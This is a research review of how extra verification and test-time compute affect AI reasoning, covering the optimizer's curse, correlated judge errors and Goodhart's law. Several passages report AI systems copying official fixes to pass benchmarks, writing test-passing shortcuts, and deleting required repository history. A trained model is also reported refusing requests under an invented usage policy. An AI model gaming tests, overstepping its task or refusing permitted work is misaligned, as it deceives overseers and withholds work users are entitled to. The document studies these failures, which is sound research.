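Two papers from 2026 use a verifier to direct computation while a model is still working on a solution. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues had a model choose its tools and search method for each problem, while a separate verifier scored every reasoning step. The system dropped weak lines of reasoning early and chose the best of ten finished solutions. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 65.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 71.2% to 81.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

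Those figures compare the whole system with a single attempt, so they include the benefit of having ten tries. But using the verifier only to choose among ten ordinary solutions brought limited gains, which suggests that directing the search also mattered. On AIME 2024, the Llama model went from solving one of the 30 problems to solving three, and Qwen went from two to four.

The gains were weaker on the hardest level of MATH, where Bilal and colleagues found the verifier less reliable. Singhi and colleagues had found the largest gains at that level. Harder problems leave more room for a verifier to help but are also harder to verify, so the overall effect depends on whether the room for improvement grows faster than the verifier's reliability falls.

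*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) treats calls to the verifier as the scarce resource. Before calling the verifier, the system rejects steps that break simple rules, for example by using an undefined symbol, and ranks the rest with a small trained model. It then makes more calls where the choice between steps looks uncertain. On MATH, the system was more accurate than best-of-n, voting and a standard step-by-step search, and used 44% fewer verifier calls.

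### Switching and rechecking within a chain of thought

Within a single answer, a reasoning model may also switch to a new approach or recheck a result it has already reached. Nobody directly sets how it divides its effort between the two, but researchers can read the chain of thought and count how often it does each.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found that early reasoning models often switch approaches too soon. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics and science questions. On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 approaches over 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess. Its first approach, which it dropped after 411 tokens, could have led to the correct answer.

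Hard problems alone could explain this pattern, since a model that is stuck will try more things and is also more likely to fail. To test this, Wang and colleagues asked other models whether each abandoned approach could have worked. They judged at least one approach correct in over 70% of wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because in a trial of the method the judging models accepted about 18% of the wrong approaches. If such mistakes are independent, an answer with ten wrong approaches has an 87% chance of containing at least one that a judging model would call correct.

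*SteadyThought* gives stronger evidence, because Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made models continue with approaches they had abandoned, starting from the point where they had switched. To prevent another switch, they blocked words that usually introduce one, such as "wait" and "however". When the continuation reached the correct answer, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to its original text.

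*SteadyThought* trained four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to switch approaches less readily. The trained models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. All the training problems were mathematical, but the models also improved at programming, by 2.9 to 11.4 points. Some of the abandoned approaches must therefore have been worth pursuing. Switching can still be the right choice when an approach has failed, and the training still allows it.

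Models seem to have the opposite problem once they have an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where the model reached a possible answer. After the first answer, over 90% of further reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, everything after the first answer took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

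The checks may have been worthwhile even though they rarely corrected an answer. Most of the answers were already right, and there was no way to tell in advance which check would find a mistake. If a right answer is worth enough, an extra two points of accuracy can justify nearly twice the tokens. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is better evidence that they allocated tokens poorly.

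Surprisingly, training models on reflection mainly improved their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on chains of thought cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and all but 0.3 points of that gain came from getting the first answer right rather than correcting it later.

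Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, distinguished two kinds of reflection that correspond closely to generation and scrutiny. In a "rethink", the model tries a different approach, and in a "recheck", it tests something it has already worked out. Reflection often made up a third or more of the steps in a chain of thought. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, with higher shares on easier problems, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

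Long and colleagues then built a record of which kinds of recheck had found errors. When a model began a kind of recheck that rarely helps, their system prompted it to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy. The system did not interrupt rethinks, which the researchers considered essential for recovering from a bad start.

Rechecking can work well when there is an error to find. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined cases where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, and found that 64% of the steps were correct before the correction and 84% after it. It also found that 20% of the corrected steps contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals.

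Together, these studies suggest that the models often misdirect their scrutiny. On hard problems, they too rarely tested an approach by following it far enough to see whether it worked, while on easy problems they rechecked finished work that was already right.

### What higher effort settings change

Users of recent models can choose a reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested these settings on eight models released in 2026, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models were tested on AIME, GPQA Diamond and two sets of tasks for agents. Agents typed commands to carry out the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, and fixed problems in real software in 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

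More effort usually raised accuracy, by amounts that varied widely. On AIME 2026, GPT-5.6-luna rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at the highest setting tested, while GPT-5.6-sol rose from 96.7% to 99.7%. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol did slightly worse at the highest setting than at the one below it, solving five tasks it had failed at the lower setting but failing eight it had solved there. Each model had only one try per task at each setting. In a separate set of tasks with four tries each, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce, so the drop on Terminal-Bench may be due to bad luck rather than harm from thinking longer.

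The added cost was more consistent. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Across all the models and tests, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks the model could solve at either.

The models spent part of the additional effort on checking. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models made more checks at the highest setting than at the lowest, both on tasks they solved at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on the Terminal-Bench tasks it solved at both settings.

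More checks helped only if they tested the right thing. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the official test for that limit. The low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 ran more checks at its highest effort setting but also rewrote a code repository's history and deleted a part that the task required it to keep.

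The models were poor at predicting from a task's description how much effort it needed. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if an external test showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest setting.

Some of that improvement comes from having a second try. On the separate set of tasks, two high-effort tries succeeded 79.9% of the time at an average cost of $6.04, while a low-effort try followed by a high-effort one succeeded 76.8% of the time at $3.80. Starting with low effort therefore mainly saves money, and this advantage depends on having a reliable test.

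Nearly all the results in this section measure accuracy on problems whose right answers the researchers know, so they can count a verifier's mistakes as failures. The experiments therefore measure how well extra thinking corrects errors in a model's estimates. They reveal little about plans that score well because the grading itself is flawed.

SWE-Bench Pro had such a flaw. The history of some repositories included the official fix, so an agent could copy it and pass the tests. The benchmark's designers wanted agents to work out the fix themselves, so a copied fix is an exploitative candidate by their standards, even if it would satisfy a user who only wanted working software. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting.

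Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate had risen from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at the highest setting in the original version, but in the corrected version it was 59.1% at both. Some models still benefited from more effort. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5% to 70.5%.

On one task, GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning turned off fixed the problem from its description and the code in 15 calls, at a cost of $0.19. At the highest setting, it used 27 calls and cost $1.00. It did the same work, then searched the repository's history and found the official fix. It replaced its own solution with that fix, ran the tests that came with it, and confirmed that its file matched the official one exactly. The extra effort went into both finding a new candidate and checking it, and the checks confirmed that the model had copied the fix correctly.

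## Errors in the agent's estimates

Suppose the hospital's managers care only about the average clock reading, so the scheduling program can go wrong only by misjudging how many minutes a plan will save. More scrutiny should then help, but how much depends on whether the errors change when the program repeats a check and on how large the worst errors are.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the program has ten plans, each of which would save exactly 10 minutes. Its simulation is unbiased, but a single run has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The program picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 19 minutes, but the managers get a plan that saves only 10.

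*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent that chooses the plan with the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overestimate that plan, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's error averages zero, because errors in the estimates don't affect which plan is truly best, so the chosen plan's error averages zero or more.

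If all the true values are equal and the errors are normal and independent, the overstatement is M(n) standard deviations of the error, where M(n) is the expected maximum from the earlier section. M(n) is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With 1,000 plans, the program's estimate would be a saving of 29 minutes, but the actual saving would still be 10.

Averaging m independent checks on each candidate divides the overstatement by the square root of m, so four checks halve it. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the overstatement, so cancelling the increase would take between four and five checks per candidate instead of one.

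The overstatement is largest when the candidates' true values are equal. When they differ, a high estimate is partly a sign of a good plan. With three candidates, the overstatement is 0.85 if their true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation of the error apart, and 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and zero, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant pointed out a problem with the numbers.

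The curse makes the agent overestimate the candidate it chooses, but considering more candidates doesn't make the choice worse under these conditions. In the earlier example with a budget of 10,000, an agent that checks 5,000 candidates once each chooses one that scores about 8.2 standard deviations above the average candidate but is actually worth 1.6. If it checks 540 candidates 17 or 18 times each, the additional checks improve both the estimate and the choice, which scores 3.4 and is worth 2.8.

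Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 questions it hadn't used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

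If each check used fresh questions, sixteen times as many questions should divide the gap by four. That is roughly what happened, even though the loops reused their questions. Larger sets didn't always lead to better instructions. Real accuracy gains grew with set size on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics problems.

A check made after the choice avoids the curse, because luck in that check can't have influenced the choice. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. If an agent rechecks its favorite and switches whenever the result is disappointing, some of the bias returns, because the new check then influences the choice.

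### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent believed about such plans before it tested them. The agent with a fixed budget made this kind of correction earlier, when it kept only a fraction of each candidate's distance from the mean. If true values and errors are both normal, that fraction, or weight, is

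w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the error.

Suppose plans save 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The program has tested one plan thoroughly and estimates that it saves 18 minutes, with an error of 2.5. It has tested another plan on only a few nights and estimates that it saves 24 minutes, with an error of 10. These estimates get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the corrected estimates are 16.4 and 12.8 minutes, and the program should prefer the first plan.

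The correction removes the average disappointment if the prior is right. A corrected estimate is the agent's best guess given everything it has observed, and the choice depends only on those observations, so choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate introduces no new bias.

However, if all the candidates are equally uncertain and share the same prior, the correction gives every estimate the same weight, so the ranking doesn't change. An agent that has tested 1,000 plans once each will expect less from the winner after the correction, but it will still carry out the same plan. It would need more checks to find out that another plan is better.

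In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) similarly distinguish overstatement from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. Regret depends only on which option the agent chooses. In their simulated experiments, choosing by the uncorrected averages reduced regret the most. Using separate parts of the data to choose an option and to estimate its value gave the least biased estimates when the options were similar, but it leaves less data for making the choice.

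The correction can still change whether an agent should replace what it already has. Hu and Tang show that if errors are independent and proposed changes have an average effect of μ, the agent should accept the best one only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². For example, if changes lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation (s) of 3, and the error (e) is 6, the agent should require a measured gain of more than 8 points.

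In their experiments, however, neither a Bayesian rule of this kind nor a second test on separate questions did better over whole runs than simply accepting any improvement. The formula assumes that each decision is the last one and that the agent knows how much changes usually help.

An agent with the wrong prior can remain overconfident even after correcting its estimates. Suppose the program tests 100 plans with an error of 10 minutes, and its prior gives true savings a standard deviation of 10 minutes when it is really 5. Its corrected estimate for the best plan will be a saving of 24 minutes, but the plan will save about 16.

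Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get the necessary probabilities. Hu and Tang estimated the spread of true effects by taking the spread of the scores and subtracting the part that noise would explain. With 16 questions, the correction brought the estimate of the winners' average advantage within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without it. This works when there are many similar candidates to learn from, but a single run gave an imprecise estimate. If a plan is unlike any the agent has tried, the agent has no such candidates to learn from.

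### Errors that checks have in common

A shared error is one that every run repeats. If the simulation leaves out the time it takes to sort patients into plan B's separate queue, for example, every run will make plan B look better than it is.

Let σ² be the variance of a single check's error and r the correlation between the errors of two checks on the same candidate. The error in the average of m checks has a variance of

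σ² × (r + (1 − r)/m)

The first term is the shared part, and repeating the check doesn't reduce it. Together, m checks reduce the error only as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones would. If r is 0.25, even a million checks reduce it less than four independent ones would, and the error never falls below half that of a single check.

The table shows how much the winner's score overstates its value when all candidates are equally good, in standard deviations of a single check's error:

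| Checks per candidate | 10 candidates, independent errors | 1,000 candidates, independent errors | 10 candidates, r = 0.25 | 1,000 candidates, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 1.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 2.14 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.62 |

When r is 0.25, the top-rated of 1,000 candidates checked 100 times each is more overrated than the top-rated of 10 candidates checked once each. An agent that generates more candidates and repeats the same test on all of them can therefore become more overconfident, however many times it runs the test.

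Errors that affect all the candidates equally do less harm. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company that compares ways to develop a field using one estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every option looks better than it is, but their order may not change. The dangerous errors recur in every check of a candidate but differ between candidates.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit for language models used as judges. The study tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors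 was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Across four datasets, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached.

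More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On one set of comparisons, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

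Changing the model family may help, though the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that, in a panel of 21 judge configurations, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. It concludes that a new family adds more than a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found a similar family effect on one dataset but not on another.

Mixing large and small models made the panel's judgments more independent. Hossain and colleagues' six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A different kind of check still has to be reasonably accurate, or the agent has to give it less weight.

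The hospital might run a different kind of check by trying plan B for one evening. Suppose this trial is no more accurate than a single run of the simulation, but its errors are unrelated to the simulation's. With r at 0.25, the variance of the error after 100 runs is 0.26 times that of a single run. Adding the appropriately weighted trial lowers it to 0.20. Without the trial, it would stay above 0.25 however many more runs were added.

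### Better tests or more compounds

Drug companies face the same choice between generating candidates and improving their tests. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. It rose even though, by one estimate, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and screening each one became much cheaper.

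In one model of drug development, companies screen compounds with a test and develop those that score above a threshold. The test's predictive validity is how well its results, with sampling noise removed, correlate with what happens later in patients. Testing more animals makes a result more reliable, but it can't raise the validity of an animal model that responds to drugs differently from people, because all the animals share that source of error.

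Over much of the range examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the success rate of selected compounds more than screening ten times as many did. In some cases, a change of 0.1 could offset even a 100-fold change in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, screening several orders of magnitude more compounds made almost no difference.

This is because, as in the fixed-budget example, the best-scoring of n compounds is expected to exceed the average compound by M(n) standard deviations times the correlation. With 10,000 compounds, the expected maximum M(n) is about 3.9. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected gain by 20%. To get the same increase only by screening more compounds, the company would have to screen about 30 times as many.

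Scannell and Bosley also compared one good test with several weaker ones in sequence. In their example, a company that uses a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome has to screen 14 compounds for each success it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it has to screen 70. The tests in each sequence were as closely correlated with each other as with the outcome.

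Making two tests less similar raises the share of selected compounds that succeed, but fewer compounds pass both, so the company has to start with more. Checking options in more varied ways can therefore require generating more of them. A second test can even make the selection worse if it closely matches the first but is only weakly related to the outcome.

These figures come from a model, not from a comparison of real research programs. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that companies ran out of diseases for which they had good tests and moved on to those with poor ones, which would explain the rising costs. The arithmetic about validity doesn't depend on this hypothesis.

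### Rare but very large errors

When errors are normally distributed, a candidate with a higher score is always better on average. This can fail when a few errors are enormous, such as when a misplaced decimal point turns 12 minutes into 1,200.

Suppose the program's estimates are exact, except that one in 1,000 contains such a slip. Suppose also that the slips vary so widely in size that the plan with the largest one always gets the highest estimate. If the plans' true values are normally distributed and the program picks the plan with the highest estimate, its pick from 10 plans will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and its pick from 100 will be 2.3 better. But its pick from 1,000 will be only 1.2 better, because there is a 63% chance that at least one estimate contains a slip. With 10,000 plans, a slip is almost certain, and the pick will be no better than the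 mean.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. Let a candidate's score be V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error, and let the agent choose at random among candidates that score at least t. As t rises without limit, the average true value of the chosen candidate approaches the average of all candidates:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

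The theorem requires the true value V to have a finite average and to be independent of the error X. The errors must be heavy-tailed, in the sense that when the sum of two errors is extremely large, it is almost always because one of them is. This is true of power laws but not of normal distributions. Very high true values must also be much rarer than equally large errors. Under these conditions, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary candidate.

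Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under other conditions, more selection helps in the long run. The average true value of the chosen candidate rises without limit as t does if true values are independent of the errors and have no upper limit, and if the chance of a large error falls quickly enough, as it does for a normal distribution.

The reassuring result depends heavily on the errors being independent of the true values. In another of their examples, true values and errors are both normally distributed, but the errors are twice as spread out and affect only candidates whose true values are within one standard deviation of the average. The very highest scores then all belong to mediocre candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value, and stricter selection picks a candidate with a lower true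 value.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, so light tails alone don't show that choosing higher scores is safe. An agent that knows the true values of some candidates can check that directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a sample of such candidates to estimate how true value varies with score rank, and to decide how large a pool to select from.

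Averaging does little to correct very large errors. If one of three checks is wrong by 1,000 minutes, the average is still wrong by more than 300. The median works much better. If each check independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of a slip, the chance that two or more of the three contain one is about three in a million. Even among 10,000 plans, there is only a 3% chance that any plan's median is affected. But if the slips come from a bug that affects every run in the same way, the median will be wrong too.

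### When checking can keep up with generation

When errors are independent and light-tailed, an agent that considers more candidates needs relatively few extra checks on each to keep its overconfidence constant. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million takes only 2.25 times as many checks per candidate. An agent that thinks for longer can easily do these checks, since the best way to split a growing budget already puts most of it into scrutiny. It will tend to choose better plans and estimate their value more accurately.

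If an agent's checks share errors, it needs different kinds of evidence, and its confidence should depend on how much those kinds differ rather than on how many times it repeats the same checks. The view that scrutiny helps is therefore most convincing for an agent that knows how its tests can fail and has other ways to evaluate its options. Even then, better estimates improve the choice only as measured by the agent's own objective.

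## Flaws in the objective that more checking does not remove

Suppose the hospital's managers want sick people to get treatment sooner, and chose the clock reading only because it was easy to collect. Plan D, which puts a greeter at the entrance, really would lower the average reading by 40 minutes, but patients would see a doctor slightly later. Running the simulation a hundred more times would make the 40-minute estimate more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether plan D is what the managers want.

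This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the popular version as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the mildest, called regressional, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will be somewhat disappointed. A Bayesian correction like the one in the previous section largely fixes this. In the extremal version, strong optimization leads to unusual options for which the correlation no longer holds. This is harder to anticipate because the measure may work well while optimization is weak.

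In the causal version, the measure and the goal usually go together because they share a cause, but the agent changes the measure without changing that cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting long answers then needn't make them more informative. Similarly, early greetings and early treatment normally go together because both depend on having enough free nurses, but plan D produces the greetings without freeing any nurses. In the fourth mechanism, which is adversarial, an agent actively manipulates the measure.

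### A rare exploit among many plans

A simple model shows how generation and scrutiny affect the danger. In it, ordinary plans' scores on the objective are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each ordinary plan's intended value equals its score. One generated plan in a thousand is exploitative, with a score of 4 but poor intended value.

If each plan independently has a 0.1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the objective, the chance that at least one of n plans does so is 1 − 0.999^n. This is about 1% for 10 plans, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000, so generating more plans raises the risk.

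Now suppose that exactly one exploit is present among 100 plans, and that each check measures a plan's score with an independent error whose standard deviation is 3. After m checks per plan, the error in a plan's average has a standard deviation of 3/√m. The averages of ordinary plans therefore have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9/m), and the highest of the 99 is typically about 2.5 times that. The exploit's average is 4, give or take 3/√m. The chance that it beats all the others is

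E[Φ((4 + 3Z/√m) / √(1 + 9/m))^99]

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is the share of the normal curve below a point.

| Checks per plan | Typical best average among ordinary plans | Exploit's average | Chance the agent chooses the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 4 ± 3 | 12% |
| 9 | 3.5 | 4 ± 1 | 66% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 4 ± 0.3 | 99% |

When each plan is checked only once, noise usually gives some ordinary plan a higher score than the plan that exploits a flaw in the objective. Over a hundred checks the noise averages out, and the exploit scores clearly higher than the rest. Without noise, its score would almost certainly have been the highest from the start.

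The next table drops the assumption that an exploit is present, and gives the overall chance that the agent ends up choosing one:

| Plans generated | 1 check each | 10 checks each | 100 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 27% | 58% |

Generation and scrutiny reinforce each other in raising the danger. Starting from 100 plans with one check each, generating ten times as many plans doubles the danger, and running ten times as many checks raises it more than fivefold. Doing both raises it more than twentyfold.

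An agent with exactly 1,000 checks could use any of the three splits on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The middle split, 100 plans with ten checks each, is the most dangerous. It is also the best at finding good ordinary plans, with an average value of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for ten plans and 1.0 for 1,000 plans. Dividing the budget well helps the agent find whatever scores highest, which here includes the exploit.

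People may still benefit from the extra checks. If none of 100 plans is an exploit, increasing the checks on each plan from one to 100 raises the average value of the chosen plan from 0.8 to 2.4. The extra checks also raise the risk of an exploit by about 8 percentage points. On average, they are worth having unless an exploit is more than about 17 standard deviations worse than an average plan. A greeter at the door is probably nowhere near that bad, but some of the plans that worry Yudkowsky would be far worse.

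### When the exploit doesn't score highest

The result depends on the exploit scoring above the best ordinary plan. If the exploit scored 1 instead of 4, the agent would choose it about 2% of the time after one check per plan and almost never after a hundred checks per plan. More checking would then protect people, because the agent would learn that ordinary plans score higher.

A wide enough search can also find ordinary plans that beat a given exploit. Among 100,000 plans there would be about a hundred exploits scoring 4, but there is a 96% chance that the best ordinary plan scores more than 4. If all exploits scored the same, an agent with accurate scores would eventually find a better ordinary plan. But a wider search will probably also find higher-scoring exploits. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy,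 and compares how fast the two grow among the top scores. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, selecting on the measure does little harm. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal. The mathematics is the same as for large errors in the previous section, but here the discrepancy is part of the objective, so measuring the score more accurately doesn't reduce it.

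Flawed objectives don't always reward an exploit more than the intended behavior. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings. For five of the nine objectives, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In one of the five, the agent controlled some cars joining a highway and was supposed to shorten journeys, but its objective was average speed. Small models learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

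Pan and colleagues also found a case in which better information made the outcome slightly worse. An agent set social-distancing rules during a simulated epidemic, and its objective counted infections and the severity of the rules but left out their political cost. When the simulation tested more people, the agent could see the state of the epidemic more accurately. Its score on the objective stayed about the same, while the true reward tended to fall. The effect was small but in the direction the model predicts when noise has been masking a flaw.

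*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of better checking that preserves a flaw. The researchers measured quality by the score from one large model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judges to imitate that score, then trained language models to score well with the smaller judges. Models trained with judges that scored immediately soon did worse by the large model's standard. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did very well by that standard, and those trained with judges that reasoned for longer scored higher still.

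However, one of the top-scoring models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had learned to refuse requests. Its refusals cited violations of a usage policy it had invented and included an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The careful judges had imitated the large model more accurately, but they had also reproduced its weakness. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness. As the judge in a creative-writing benchmark, it preferred the Llama model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

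### Checks that bear on intended value

The hospital could check plan D in a different way, such as by recording when patients see a doctor or asking the managers whether they like the plan. Such checks can remove exploits because they measure something the objective leaves out. If each check independently catches 30% of exploits, about 3% (0.7^10) survive ten checks. For an agent with 100 plans and accurate scores, ten checks would reduce the chance of choosing an exploit from 9.4% to about 0.3%.

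The agent can check its highest-scoring plan first and move on to the next only if that plan fails. This works well when exploits are rare. But if 50 of the 100 plans are exploits and all of them outscore the ordinary ones, the agent may have to reject all 50, and there is a 76% chance that at least one passes ten checks. Getting this chance below 1% takes 24 checks per plan. Doubling the number of exploits adds only about two checks per plan, so independent checks of this kind can keep up as the agent generates more plans.

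*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares one objective, passing automated tests, with the opinions of software maintainers. The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI systems. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to some for poor style, and to others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Many of these changes therefore fell short without exploiting the tests, but the review found defects that rerunning the tests would have missed.

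People also reject good work. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had adopted. If the agent needs ten such approvals, it may reject most good plans along with the bad ones and then have to generate more.

More tests of the same kind are less useful than a different kind of check. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems with some tests visible and others hidden. The hidden tests caught many solutions that exploited the visible ones, but in three cases Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a shortcut that passed both, because the hidden tests came from the same poorly chosen collection. Language models that read the code detected shortcuts better than the hidden tests did. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) similarly distinguishes new inputs from new evaluators. New inputs can expose a solution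 that memorized the old ones, but not a weakness in the judge used for both.

A judge's access to information may matter more than its capability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that could see the source document behind an answer with judges that couldn't. On an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5, judges without the document scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and stronger models did barely better than weaker ones. Every judge with the document scored at least 0.775.

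### Blind spots that checks share

The 3% figure assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching an exploit. Suppose instead that one exploit in ten is invisible to every check, and that each check has an independent one-in-three chance of catching any of the others. A single check still catches 30% of exploits, but about 12% now survive ten checks, and more checks can't bring that below 10%. If all the checks catch the same 30%, the other 70% always survive.

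A larger search then undoes much of the benefit of checking. If one plan in 1,000 is exploitative and no check can detect one exploit in ten, one plan in 10,000 is an undetectable exploit. The chance that at least one is present is about 10% among 1,000 plans and 63% among 10,000. An agent that adds unlimited checks but also generates 10,000 plans instead of 1,000 is therefore no safer, because 1,000 unchecked plans also have about a 63% chance of containing an exploit.

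Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, found this pattern in an experiment with robots. A robot arm generated several possible movements at a time, and a simulator with errors in its predicted object positions scored each one for safety and progress. A strict filter then kept only the movements the simulator predicted to be safe. At the same decision points, the filter let through an unsafe choice 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. The flaw was in the simulator's predictions, not in the objective, but a check on intended value with similar errors would fail in the same way. Khattar and colleagues point out that no rule based on the simulator's own predictions can remove these choices.

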